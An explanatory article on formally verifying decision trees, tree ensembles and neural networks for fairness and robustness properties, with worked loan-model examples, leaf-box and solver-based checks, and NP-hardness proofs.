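# Formal verification of decision trees and neural networks for fairness and robustness, and its limits

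## What does it mean to prove something about a decision model?

Formal verification of a machine-learning model means proving mathematically that the model has a stated property on every input in a given range, or finding an input on which the property fails. Engineers developed the methods for circuits and computer programs, and researchers later adapted them to models learned from data. Some of these models make decisions about people, such as whether a bank should lend to an applicant and how much. Someone responsible for such a model might want to know that an applicant's sex never changes the decision, or that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

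We can prove statements about a trained model because it is a fixed, exactly defined function f, however it was trained. The function takes an application, written as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a decision f(x).

### From application to decision

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one attribute with a threshold (is income below 30?), and an application follows the matching branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Because of this, the applications that reach a given leaf form a box, meaning an interval in each attribute. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives the example of a leaf whose box is "age below 50 and height at least 200", with every other attribute unrestricted. The boxes never overlap and together cover every possible input, so a tree is equivalent to a finite list of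 boxes with one answer for each.

Here is a small one, adapted from Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*. Their imaginary bank has records of five customers, with income in thousands of dollars, number of children and the length of the current contract. A tree that a computer might learn from those records is:

| Contract length | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
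| below 10 | below 30 | no |
| below 10 | 30 or more | high |
| 10 or more | below 50 | medium |
| 10 or more | 50 or more | high |

This loan tree reproduces the bank's decision for all five customers. It doesn't use the number of children, and none of its leaves holds "low", although the bank's scale is "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

Real lenders would rarely use just one tree. A tree ensemble runs many trees on the same application and adds up the numbers at the leaves they reach. In the usual method, described in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025), the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−c(x))), turns the sum c(x) = T₁(x) + … + Tₘ(x) into a probability, and the model answers yes if that probability is at least 0.5. The paper's toy example has two trees that recommend television shows from three attributes. For the input (6,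 2, 14), the trees contribute 0.1 and −1.2. The total of −1.1 becomes a probability of about 0.25, so the answer is no. Raising the last attribute from 14 to 17 changes the second tree's contribution to 0.6, which brings the total to 0.7, the probability to about 0.67 and the answer to yes. Working ensembles are much bigger. XGBoost, a popular program for training them, does well with 100 trees of depth five or six. According to *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), practitioners prefer tree ensembles for tables of data, where they outperform deep neural networks, and records about people usually come as tables.

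A neural network passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. Much of the verification literature focuses on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, a unit might have weight 0.5 on income, weight −2 on the number of children and bias −10. For an applicant with income 30 and one child, the total is 15 − 2 − 10 = 3, and the unit outputs 3. For an applicant with income 10 and one child, the total is −7, and the unit outputs 0. The last layer holds one score for each possible decision, and the network chooses the decision with the highest score. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a network has no short list of boxes to read, and nobody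 can tell from the weights which applications will get which answer.

### Testing and proving

The usual way to check a model is to run it on many inputs and look at the outputs, but this only shows how the model behaves on those inputs. Testing every input is rarely possible. A form with twenty attributes of ten values each allows 10²⁰ different applications, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the number of inputs is effectively infinite when attributes can take any real value. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one application in a million, a thousand random tests have about one chance in a thousand of finding such a case, but a lender that scores several million applications will probably encounter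 one.

A proof avoids this problem by covering whole sets of inputs at once. For example, every application in a leaf box receives the same answer, so checking the box once is enough for all of them.

What gets proved is a property: a precise statement that the model's outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated range. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, put the general form as

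∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

or in words, for all inputs x, if x meets condition P then the output meets condition Q. They take an example from a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A counterexample is an input that meets P and whose output breaks Q. The range in P matters as much as the requirement in Q, because a property proved for incomes up to 200 carries no promise about an income of 250.

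### The three answers of a verifier

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a property. It either proves that the model has the property, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

Many verifiers search for a violation using a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical or arithmetic conditions. The verifier first writes the model as conditions. This is easy for a tree, since each leaf becomes one rule, such as "if contract length is below 10 and income is below 30, the loan is refused". The verifier then adds P and the *opposite* of Q, and the solver looks for an application that satisfies all the conditions.

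If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such application exists, and the property is proved. If it returns "satisfiable", it also gives the values it found, which are the counterexample. If it runs out of time first, the property may be true or false, however long the solver searched.

This reversal confuses newcomers, because "unsatisfiable" sounds like bad news but means the property holds. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that VNN-LIB, the common query language for neural network verifiers, accepts only searches for satisfying values, so users have to negate their property by hand. A user who negates it wrongly can get a correct proof of the wrong statement. The revision in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same form of question (does an input exist that meets all the conditions?) but gives it an exact mathematical meaning, which the first version lacked.

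A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Neither quality is worth much alone. For example, a program that returns "unknown" for every property is sound. If a program instead tests a thousand random inputs and reports the property as proved when none of them fails, it is unsound, even if it is often right. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use approximations. They compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every real output but may contain others too. If that set extends outside Q, the result is inconclusive, because the real outputs may still all lie inside Q.

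Papers define completeness slightly differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the definition above, which requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires only that a complete verifier recognise every true property as true.

The scoring of the field's annual contest suggests how specialists rank these failings. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". A wrong answer lost it 150 points, enough to cancel fifteen right ones. When two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network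 on it. Anyone with a copy of the model can do the same, but there is no such quick check for a claim that no counterexample exists, which is why soundness matters so much.

Timeouts happen because the search can be extremely hard. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a search through Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these.

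NP-hardness describes the worst case. Fortnow notes that even if no method is fast on every instance, solvers may work well on the instances people care about. A verifier may therefore check a particular bank's model in seconds even when the general verification problem is NP-hard. But nobody can guarantee in advance that it will finish in reasonable time on the next model.

### Four properties

Most work on fairness and robustness concerns four properties. In the formulas, x and x′ are two applications and xⱼ is the value of attribute j.

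**Attribute independence.** Changing only the protected attribute p, such as sex or race, never changes the decision:

∀x, x′: (xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ p) ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Ahmad and colleagues define the negation, calling a model *sensitive* to an attribute if two inputs that differ only in that attribute receive different decisions, as the television inputs ending in 14 and 17 do. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also ask whether such a pair exists for protected attributes. Other papers call insensitivity fairness or the absence of causal discrimination, though Ahmad and colleagues caution that it is one of many competing definitions of fairness. It concerns pairs of individuals, whereas group fairness compares statistics such as approval rates between groups.

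**Monotonicity.** Raising a chosen attribute i, such as income, with all else equal never lowers the output:

∀x, x′: (xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i) ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Sharma and Wehrheim call the "all else equal" version weak monotonicity and contrast it with strong monotonicity, in which the other attributes may differ in any way. If two applicants have the same income, each has an income no higher than the other's, so under the strong version each must get a loan no larger than the other's, and the two loans must be equal. A model that is strongly monotone in income therefore cannot use anything except income. It is easy to write down the strong version by accident. For example, the monotonicity formula in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) leaves the other inputs free.

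**Local robustness.** Every application within a small distance ε of one given application x₀ gets the same decision as x₀:

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀)

The bars stand for a distance, often the largest change in any single attribute, which makes the neighbourhood of x₀ a box.

**Global robustness.** The same requirement, made of every application instead of one:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

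Taken literally, this last property is nearly useless because, as Boetius and Leue observe, it forces a network to give the same output for all inputs. If the attributes vary continuously, any two applicants can be linked by a chain of possible applicants, each less than ε from the next. The property requires each neighbouring pair to get the same decision, so the applicants at the two ends must get the same decision too. Any model that approves some applicants and rejects others has a decision boundary, and two applicants just either side of it are a counterexample.

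Researchers therefore weaken the requirement near the boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, demand the same decision only where the network's confidence, the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the possible decisions, exceeds a threshold κ:

∀x, x′: (‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ) ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

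Borderline applicants may then receive either decision, as long as the network's confidence is low for them. Another remedy limits how much the scores may differ between neighbours and leaves the decision out of the formula.

Local robustness, unlike the other three properties, concerns one fixed input, which affects how hard it is to prove. The verifier can compute f(x₀) once, and this fixes the answer every neighbour must receive, so a single run of the model on a neighbour is enough to expose a violation. Attribute independence, monotonicity and global robustness compare two runs of the same model, and both inputs vary over the whole input space. A violation of these properties therefore always involves a pair of inputs, such as two applicants who differ only in sex and get different loan decisions.

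Verifiers that accept only one input and one output can still handle such properties through self-composition. The user combines two copies of the model into one larger model, which takes the pair (x, x′) and returns the pair (f(x), f(x′)). The property then becomes an ordinary condition on the larger model, but the verifier has twice as many inputs to search over and two copies of every internal calculation. VNN-LIB 2.0 can somewhat reduce this extra work by letting users declare the same network twice and mark the copies as equal. Roy and colleagues expect large reductions in computation when the solver reuses what it deduces about one copy for the other. In the first version, users had to merge the copies into a single file beforehand, so they verified a different file from the one they ran.

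## What can be proved about a single decision tree?

A single decision tree is the easiest kind of model to verify. It amounts to a finite list of leaf boxes, so a short program can check a claim about every possible application by going through the list. For attribute independence, monotonicity and local robustness, such a program is sound and complete, and it runs fast even on large trees.

### Computing the leaf boxes

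*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute the boxes. The box at the top of the tree is the whole input space, and each test splits the current box in two by dividing one attribute's interval. In the loan tree, the first test splits contract length at 10. The next test splits income, at 30 for short contracts and at 50 for long ones. A program that follows every branch finds all the boxes in time proportional to the number of nodes (tests and leaves) times the number of attributes.

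Here are the boxes of the loan tree again, with a letter for each leaf. None of them restricts the number of children.

| Leaf | Contract length | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 10 | below 30 | no |
| B | below 10 | 30 or more | high |
| C | 10 or more | below 50 | medium |
| D | 10 or more | 50 or more | high |

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) that a tree with k tests on every path has 2ᵏ leaves, which is 64 at depth six and about a million at depth twenty. Real trees usually stay well below this limit, because training programs normally put at least one record in each leaf. A tree trained this way on 10,000 past loans has at most 10,000 leaves.

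We could also divide the input space at every threshold in the model, as Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) do for models with many trees in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. The resulting list of cells is finite but can be very long. For the loan tree, it has six cells (three income ranges times two contract ranges), compared with four boxes. But 20 attributes with one threshold each give over a million cells, while a tree with 20 tests has only 21 leaves.

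### Threshold rules

The simplest properties concern one application at a time. Suppose a lender has a rule that nobody with an income below 30 gets a loan. A program checks whether the income interval of any leaf that grants a loan reaches below 30. If one does, any application in that leaf's box with an income below 30 is a counterexample. If none does, the program has proved that the tree follows the rule.

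The loan tree breaks this rule at leaf C, which grants a medium loan at any income below 50. The bank's records break it too, since one customer with an income of 25.5 got a medium loan. The tree also grants a medium loan to an applicant with no income and a contract length of 10, which is a much more extreme case than any in the records. A weaker rule, that nobody with an income below 30 gets a *high* loan, does hold, because only leaves B and D grant high loans and their incomes start at 30 and 50. If the lender raises the limit to 40, the weaker rule fails at leaf B for incomes from 30 up to 40.

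Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani treat a similar property, which they call plausibility of range: every output must lie within a stated range. For a tree that sets credit limits, the range might be 0 to 50,000. The program only has to read the number in each leaf. Their tool, VoTE, passes each box and its output to a property checker and returns a failing box as the counterexample. A box is more useful to a lender than a single failing application because it describes everyone the failure affects.

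### Comparing leaves in pairs

Attribute independence is harder because it compares two applications. Nobody can try all pairs of applicants, but a program can try all pairs of leaves. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, give a test that, for a single tree, comes down to this:

1. Take every two leaves with different decisions.
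2. Check whether their intervals overlap in every attribute except the protected one.
3. If some pair overlaps, the tree violates attribute independence. If no pair does, the property is proved.

Two intervals overlap if they share at least one value. "Below 30" and "30 or more" meet at 30 but have no income in common, so the program has to track whether each interval includes its endpoints.

If two boxes with different decisions overlap in every unprotected attribute, there is always a violation. Some combination of unprotected values fits both boxes. Boxes of a single tree never share a point, so these two must be separate in the protected attribute. Two applicants with the same unprotected values, and a protected value from each box, therefore differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions.

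Conversely, if the program finds no overlap, no such applicants exist. If two did exist, they would land in different leaves, since their decisions differ, and their shared values would lie in the intervals of both leaves. Those leaves would therefore overlap in every unprotected attribute, and the program would find them.

A tree with L leaves and n attributes needs at most n × L(L − 1)/2 interval comparisons. With 20 attributes, that is 40,320 comparisons for 64 leaves and about a billion for 10,000 leaves. An ordinary computer can do a billion such comparisons in seconds.

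A lender may need the property only for some applicants. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a guarantee that gender makes no difference for customers with a monthly salary above $4,000. To check this, the program cuts every box down to that salary range, drops the boxes that become empty, and compares the rest. Their own algorithm also searches for conditions under which the guarantee holds and writes them as short logical formulas.

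### Reading an attribute without using it

If a tree contains no test on sex, changing an applicant's sex can't change the path through the tree. Checking the list of tests is therefore enough to prove attribute independence for sex. The loan tree is independent of the number of children because it contains no test on that attribute.

A tree can also test an attribute and still be independent of it. Suppose the bank's records include sex, and a training program produces this variant of the loan tree:

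| Contract length | Sex | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 | female | below 30 | no |
| below 10 | female | 30 or more | high |
| below 10 | male | below 30 | no |
| below 10 | male | 30 or more | high |
| 10 or more | any | below 50 | medium |
| 10 or more | any | 50 or more | high |

The tree's six leaves form eleven pairs with different decisions. The two pairs to check most carefully are "female, below 30" against "male, 30 or more", and the same pair with the sexes exchanged. In both, the two leaves have no income in common. The leaves in each of the other nine pairs also do not overlap in income or in contract length, so the property is proved, even though the tree tests sex for every applicant with a short contract.

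If the income threshold for men rises from 30 to 35, the leaf that refuses men with incomes below 35 overlaps with the leaf that gives women a high loan at incomes of 30 or more. A man with an income of 32 and a contract length of 5 then gets no loan, while a woman with the same income and contract length gets a high one.

Tests that look pointless, like the one on sex, occur in practice. Training programs choose tests that make the records on each side more alike, so a test may separate a group with 60% refusals from one with 80%, even though the majority answer is "no" in both. Sex then affects the percentages but not the decision. If the bank also uses the percentages to set interest rates, it has to check the property for them too.

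An overlap between two boxes sometimes contains no possible applicant, for instance because the number of children would have to lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, give a less obvious example, a bonus model with three yes-or-no columns for "male", "female" and "goals achieved". The model pays a bonus if "goals achieved" is yes and at least one of the other two columns is yes. They assume that exactly one of "male" and "female" is yes for every employee, so the bonus depends only on the goals. But a program that changes the "male" column alone will compare a man who met his goals with an employee who is neither male nor female, and will report a violation. The remedy is to treat the two columns together as the protected attribute and ignore combinations that can't occur.

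However, ignoring impossible combinations can hide a problem. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, the protected attribute a is "yes" when exactly one of two other attributes, b and c, is "yes", and "no" otherwise. A model whose decision is simply the value of a still passes, because no two possible people differ only in a, so there is no pair to compare.

### Monotonicity

To check monotonicity in an attribute such as income, the program again takes pairs of leaves with different decisions and checks whether they overlap in all the other attributes. If they do, one leaf lies entirely below the other in income, because their boxes share no point. The pair violates monotonicity if the lower leaf has the better decision.

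The loan tree has five pairs to check. (B and D both give a high loan, so they can't conflict.)

| Leaves | Raising income | Raising contract length |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | same contracts; "no" becomes "high" | no shared income |
| A and C | no shared contract length | incomes below 30; "no" becomes "medium" |
| A and D | no shared contract length | no shared income |
| B and C | no shared contract length | incomes from 30 up to 50; "high" becomes "medium" |
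| C and D | same contracts; "medium" becomes "high" | no shared income |

The income column contains only improvements, so the tree is monotone in income. This holds for every combination of income, contract length and number of children, including those the bank has never seen.

The tree is not monotone in contract length, because of leaves B and C. At an income of 30, increasing the contract length from 9 to 10 lowers the loan from "high" to "medium". The same happens at any income of at least 30 but below 50, whenever the contract length rises from below 10 to 10 or more.

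*Classification Trees for Problems with Monotonicity Constraints* (Potharst and Feelders, 2002) gives a version of this test that covers all attributes in one pass. It uses two corners of each leaf's box: the minimal corner, with the lowest value of every attribute, and the maximal corner, with the highest. A tree fails if the minimal corner of a leaf with a better decision is below the maximal corner of a leaf with a worse one in every attribute. Some applicant in the first leaf is then no stronger in any attribute than some applicant in the second, yet gets a better decision. Raising the weaker applicant's attributes one at a time to match the stronger applicant's must worsen the decision at some step, and that step violates monotonicity in a single attribute.

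Potharst and Feelders also warn that standard training programs generally don't produce monotone trees, even from monotone data. The bank's five records fit this warning, since a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. The customers with contract lengths of 2 and 5 got no loan, those with 11 and 15 got medium loans, and the one with 20 got a high loan. But no customer had both a short contract and an income of 30 or more, so leaf B, which causes the violation, is based on no data. A training program would normally avoid an empty leaf, but a leaf with one or two unusual records can cause the same problem. Running the tree on the bank's records would not reveal the violation, because the tree gets all five right.

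### Asking a solver instead

Sharma and Wehrheim, who devised the loan tree, found the same violation with Z3, a widely used constraint solver of the SMT kind, which handles logic and arithmetic together. Their query describes two applicants, each with an income, a contract length and a loan. The four leaf rules appear twice, once for each applicant, with the loans coded as 0 for "no", 1 for "medium" and 2 for "high". Two more conditions follow:

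- The first applicant's contract is no longer than the second's, and their incomes are equal.
- The first applicant's loan is *not* less than or equal to the second's.

Z3 returned "satisfiable", with an income of 30 for both applicants, contract lengths of 9 and 10, and loans of 2 and 1.

Sharma and Wehrheim describe this in their text as a query about income, but the printed conditions test contract length, and the two questions have opposite answers. To ask about income, we would make the contract lengths equal and require the first income to be no higher than the second. The table above shows that no pair of applicants satisfies those conditions together with a drop in the loan, so a solver would return "unsatisfiable", which proves that the tree never reduces the loan because of a higher income. Anyone who relied on the text alone would wrongly conclude that it sometimes does.

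For a single tree, comparing boxes is simpler than calling a solver, but a solver makes it easy to add conditions, such as requiring exactly one of the "male" and "female" columns to be yes. Speed is rarely a problem. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani cite work by Bastani and colleagues, who trained a neural network to play Pong and extracted a decision tree from it. An off-the-shelf SMT solver proved properties of that tree within seconds.

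### Robustness around one applicant

Local robustness needs no pairs of leaves, since one applicant x₀ is fixed. The program only has to find the nearest leaf whose decision differs from f(x₀). Chen and colleagues measure the distance to a leaf attribute by attribute. If the applicant's value already lies in the leaf's interval, the distance for that attribute is zero. Otherwise it is the gap to the nearest end of the interval. The distance to the whole box is the largest of these, and the smallest distance to any leaf with a different decision is

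r = min over leaves ℓ with f(ℓ) ≠ f(x₀) of maxⱼ dⱼ(x₀, ℓ)

where dⱼ is the distance in attribute j. Every applicant closer to x₀ than r gets the same decision as x₀, and there are applicants at r, or just beyond it, who don't.

The bank's fifth customer has an income of 39, a contract length of 11 and a medium loan. Leaf D requires income to rise by 11. Leaf A requires income to fall by just over 9 and the contract length by just over 1, so its distance is the larger change, 9. Leaf B requires only the contract length to fall, by just over 1. So r is 1, and the nearest different decision is a bigger loan for a shorter contract, which is the monotonicity failure again.

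This calculation treats a thousand dollars of income and one unit of contract length as equally large changes, which is arbitrary. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 is always a tenth of the attribute's range. A lender could choose other scales, which would change the value of r.

Computing every leaf box and then every distance takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of attributes. Chen and colleagues' faster program keeps only the largest change needed so far as it walks down a branch, instead of comparing the applicant with a complete box at each leaf. Each new test either raises that number or leaves it the same. Their main result for single trees is that this finds the exact value of r in time proportional to the number of nodes, however many attributes there are.

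The method also works for other box-shaped neighbourhoods. For example, if we let an applicant's sex vary and hold all other attributes fixed, the program determines whether the applicant would have got a different decision as a member of the other sex. Calzavara and colleagues consider such one-applicant guarantees rather weak, because they cover only the people who were checked. They point out that minorities, for whom fairness matters most, may be poorly represented in the test data.

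### How the cost grows

All the checks in this section take polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. Doubling the number of leaves doubles the work of checking a threshold rule and roughly quadruples the work of comparing pairs of leaves. Ahmad and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with the polynomial result for attribute independence. The linear-time algorithm checks one given applicant, but comparing pairs of leaves covers all applicants at once, still in polynomial time.

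Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, prove a broader result for models whose attributes and decisions are all yes-or-no. They study nine questions about such models, including whether an attribute is irrelevant to a decision (which they suggest as a test for bias), whether the model is monotone in an attribute, and whether some condition is mandatory for a decision, much like the threshold rules above. For a decision tree, six of the nine questions can be answered in polynomial time. The other three require lists that can be exponentially long, so no program can always print them quickly, but the time between one item and the next stays polynomial. For random forests, boosted trees and the two kinds of neural network they study, all nine questions are NP-hard, even when the three list questions require only one item.

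## Why is the same proof harder for forests and boosted trees?

An ensemble divides applicants into boxes just as a single tree does, and comparing the boxes in pairs would still prove or refute attribute independence. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so there may be far too many to list. The problem is NP-hard even if each tree contains only one test. Verifiers can still handle many models with hundreds of trees, because a solver can rule out huge numbers of boxes without checking each one.

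The two common kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and boosted trees, differ mainly in how they are trained. In a random forest, each tree is trained separately on a random sample of the records, and the model averages the trees' outputs. In gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up the outputs. A verifier can treat both as sums, because dividing a total by the number of trees doesn't change whether it is above zero. Some forests take a majority vote instead, but for a yes-or-no decision that is also a sum, with each tree contributing +1 or −1.

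### One leaf from every tree

An application reaches one leaf in every tree. It reaches a particular combination of leaves exactly when it lies in all of their boxes. The intersection of these boxes is also a box, which we can call a region, and every application in a region gets the same total.

The television ensemble of Ahmad and colleagues is small enough to work through. Each of its two trees has four leaves:

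| Leaf | Box | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | x₁ below 10, x₂ below 5 | 0.1 |
| 1b | x₁ below 10, x₂ at least 5 | 1.1 |
| 1c | x₁ at least 10, x₃ below 10 | 1.2 |
| 1d | x₁ at least 10, x₃ at least 10 | 1.1 |
| 2a | x₂ below 3, x₃ below 15 | −1.2 |
| 2b | x₂ below 3, x₃ at least 15 | 0.6 |
| 2c | x₂ at least 3, x₁ below 7 | 10 |
| 2d | x₂ at least 3, x₁ at least 7 | −10 |

There are sixteen ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Five are impossible (for example, leaf 1b needs x₂ to be at least 5, while leaf 2a needs it below 3), which leaves eleven regions. To check independence from x₁, we compare the regions as we compared leaves. Region 1a–2c has a total of 10.1, region 1a–2d has a total of −9.9, and the two overlap in x₂ and x₃. The inputs (6, 4, 14) and (8, 4, 14) are therefore a counterexample.

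With K trees of n leaves each, there are up to nᴷ combinations of one leaf from each tree. For 100 trees of depth six, that is 64¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰. Most of these combinations may be empty, meaning that no input reaches all their leaves. Chen and colleagues give a second upper limit of roughly (2Kn)ᵈ on the number of non-empty combinations, where d is the number of attributes. For the same 100 trees, this limit is about two trillion with three attributes and about 10⁸² with twenty.

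So a model with only a few trees or only a few attributes stays manageable. Ahmad and colleagues say the problem remains NP-hard for a fixed number of trees if their depth may vary, but this seems to conflict with the first limit, because two trees with n leaves each together have at most n² regions, however deep they are.

VoTE, the tool that passes boxes to a property checker, lists an ensemble's regions one by one. Devos and colleagues note that the number of regions grows exponentially, which limits the tool.

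Checking each tree separately would take much less computation. If no tree's output changes with the protected attribute, the total can't change either, and the property is proved. But if some tree's output does change, the property may still hold. One tree might add 0.3 for men while another subtracts 0.3, so the two cancel. Or a tree might add a whole point for men, but the other trees might never bring the total close enough to zero for that point to change the decision. To find out whether the property holds, we need to know which totals the other trees can produce together, which is what makes the problem hard.

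### Turning a logic puzzle into an ensemble

To prove that attribute independence is NP-hard, Ahmad and colleagues start from 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem about yes-or-no variables. Each clause in the problem lists three conditions, such as "v₁ is yes, or v₂ is no, or v₃ is no", and at least one must hold. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause.

Each clause becomes a tree of depth three that tests the clause's three variables in turn. As soon as one condition holds, the path ends at a leaf with value 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of clauses. If all three fail, it ends at a leaf with value −1. One more tree, bringing the total to m + 1, tests a new variable q, which serves as the protected attribute. This tree gives 1/(m + 1) if q is yes and −1 if q is no.

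If q is yes and the other variables satisfy every clause, every tree outputs 1/(m + 1), so the total is 1 and the decision is yes. If any tree outputs −1, the total is at most −1 + m/(m + 1), which is below zero, so the decision is no.

So the decision is always no when q is no. Changing q to yes changes the decision only if the other variables satisfy every clause. The ensemble therefore violates independence from q exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could check attribute independence quickly for every ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

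For example, take the clauses "v₁ or v₂ or v₃" and "v₁ or not v₂ or not v₃". There are three trees, with leaves worth ⅓ and −1. Setting v₁ to yes satisfies both clauses, so the total is 1 if q is yes and −⅓ if q is no.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gave an earlier proof that also built trees from clauses. It showed that finding any input with a positive total is NP-complete, meaning the problem is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. The proof didn't settle the case of a single protected attribute, which is usually the one a lender cares about.

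### Trees with a single test

The clause proof needs trees of depth three because each clause has three variables, and the puzzle becomes easy with only two. In 2026, Varshney and colleagues closed this gap for shallower trees with a different puzzle, subset sum, in which the task is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target k.

The ensemble has one tree for each number. Each tree tests a single yes-or-no attribute and outputs its number for yes and 0 for no. One more tree tests the protected attribute and outputs −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5.

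Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. The protected tree is then worth −11.5 or −10.5. Here are some of the possible applicants:

| Trees switched on | Their sum | Total with −11.5 | Total with −10.5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | −3.5 | −2.5 | no both times |
| 3 and 8 | 11 | −0.5 | 0.5 | changes |
| 5 and 8 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.5 | yes both times |

The protected attribute moves the total by only one point, from half a point below the target to half a point above it. The other trees give whole numbers, so the decision can change only if their sum is exactly 11. The ensemble therefore depends on the protected attribute exactly when some of the numbers add up to 11, as 3 and 8 do.

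If the target is 12 instead, the protected tree is worth −12.5 or −11.5. No selection from 3, 5 and 8 adds up to 12, so the decision never depends on the protected attribute, even though one of the trees tests it. But if we add a tree worth 1, the decision can depend on the protected attribute, because 3 + 8 + 1 = 12. This happens even though the new tree doesn't test that attribute. A lender that retrains a model with a few more trees therefore has to repeat the proof.

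Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, a program can keep a table of every reachable sum and update it for each tree. Rounding the leaf values coarsely therefore makes ensembles of one-test trees tractable, though it loses some precision. The clause proof still applies after rounding, because its trees contain only two different values.

Both proofs concern the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues already suspected that models produced by ordinary training programs might be easier, and built a solver-based method to test this.

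### Writing the trees as equations

Their method finds the smallest change to an input that alters the decision, such as the smallest edit that gets a spam message past a filter. It translates the ensemble into linear equations and inequalities and gives these to a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The loan tree shows how the translation works. Its tests become three variables, each 0 or 1: let s be 1 if the contract length is below 10, u be 1 if income is below 30, and w be 1 if income is below 50. Each leaf A to D also gets a variable, which should be 1 if the applicant reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The conditions are:

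- u ≤ w, because an income below 30 is also below 50.
- A + B + C + D = 1, because the applicant reaches exactly one leaf.
- A + B = s, because short contracts lead to leaf A or B.
- A ≤ u ≤ 1 − B, because an applicant at A has an income below 30 and an applicant at B doesn't.
- C ≤ w ≤ 1 − D, for the same reason at an income of 50.

An applicant with a contract length of 5 and an income of 40 has s = 1, u = 0 and w = 1. The third condition requires A + B = 1 and the fourth requires A = 0, so B, the leaf for a high loan, must be 1.

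The tree's output is the sum of each leaf's value times that leaf's variable. An ensemble's total is a longer sum of the same kind, and trees that share a test also use the same variable for it.

A mixed-integer solver typically uses a method called branch and bound. It first lets every variable take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. If even this relaxed problem has no solution, no applicant satisfies the conditions. Otherwise the solver picks a variable that should be whole but came out as, say, 0.4, and tries 0 and 1 as separate cases. It repeats this within each case until it finds a solution or has ruled out every case. Kantchelian and colleagues require only the test variables to be whole, because the conditions then force each leaf variable to 0 or 1 as well, so the solver has fewer variables to split on.

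To check attribute independence, the verifier encodes all the conditions twice, once for each applicant. It sets the two copies' test variables equal for every unprotected attribute and requires the total to be above zero in one copy and below zero in the other.

### How large a change counts?

In practice, researchers usually ask for more than a change of sign. Ahmad and colleagues set a gap g and look for a pair in which one applicant's probability is at least 0.5 + g and the other's is at most 0.5 − g. In terms of the totals, one must be at least δ and the other at most −δ, where

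δ = ln((0.5 + g)/(0.5 − g))

Their experiments use g = 0.15, which makes δ about 0.62. Changing x₃ from 14 to 17 in the television ensemble raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.67, so that pair counts. That pair would not count at g = 0.2, but the pair that differs in x₁ still would, because its probabilities are close to 1 and 0.

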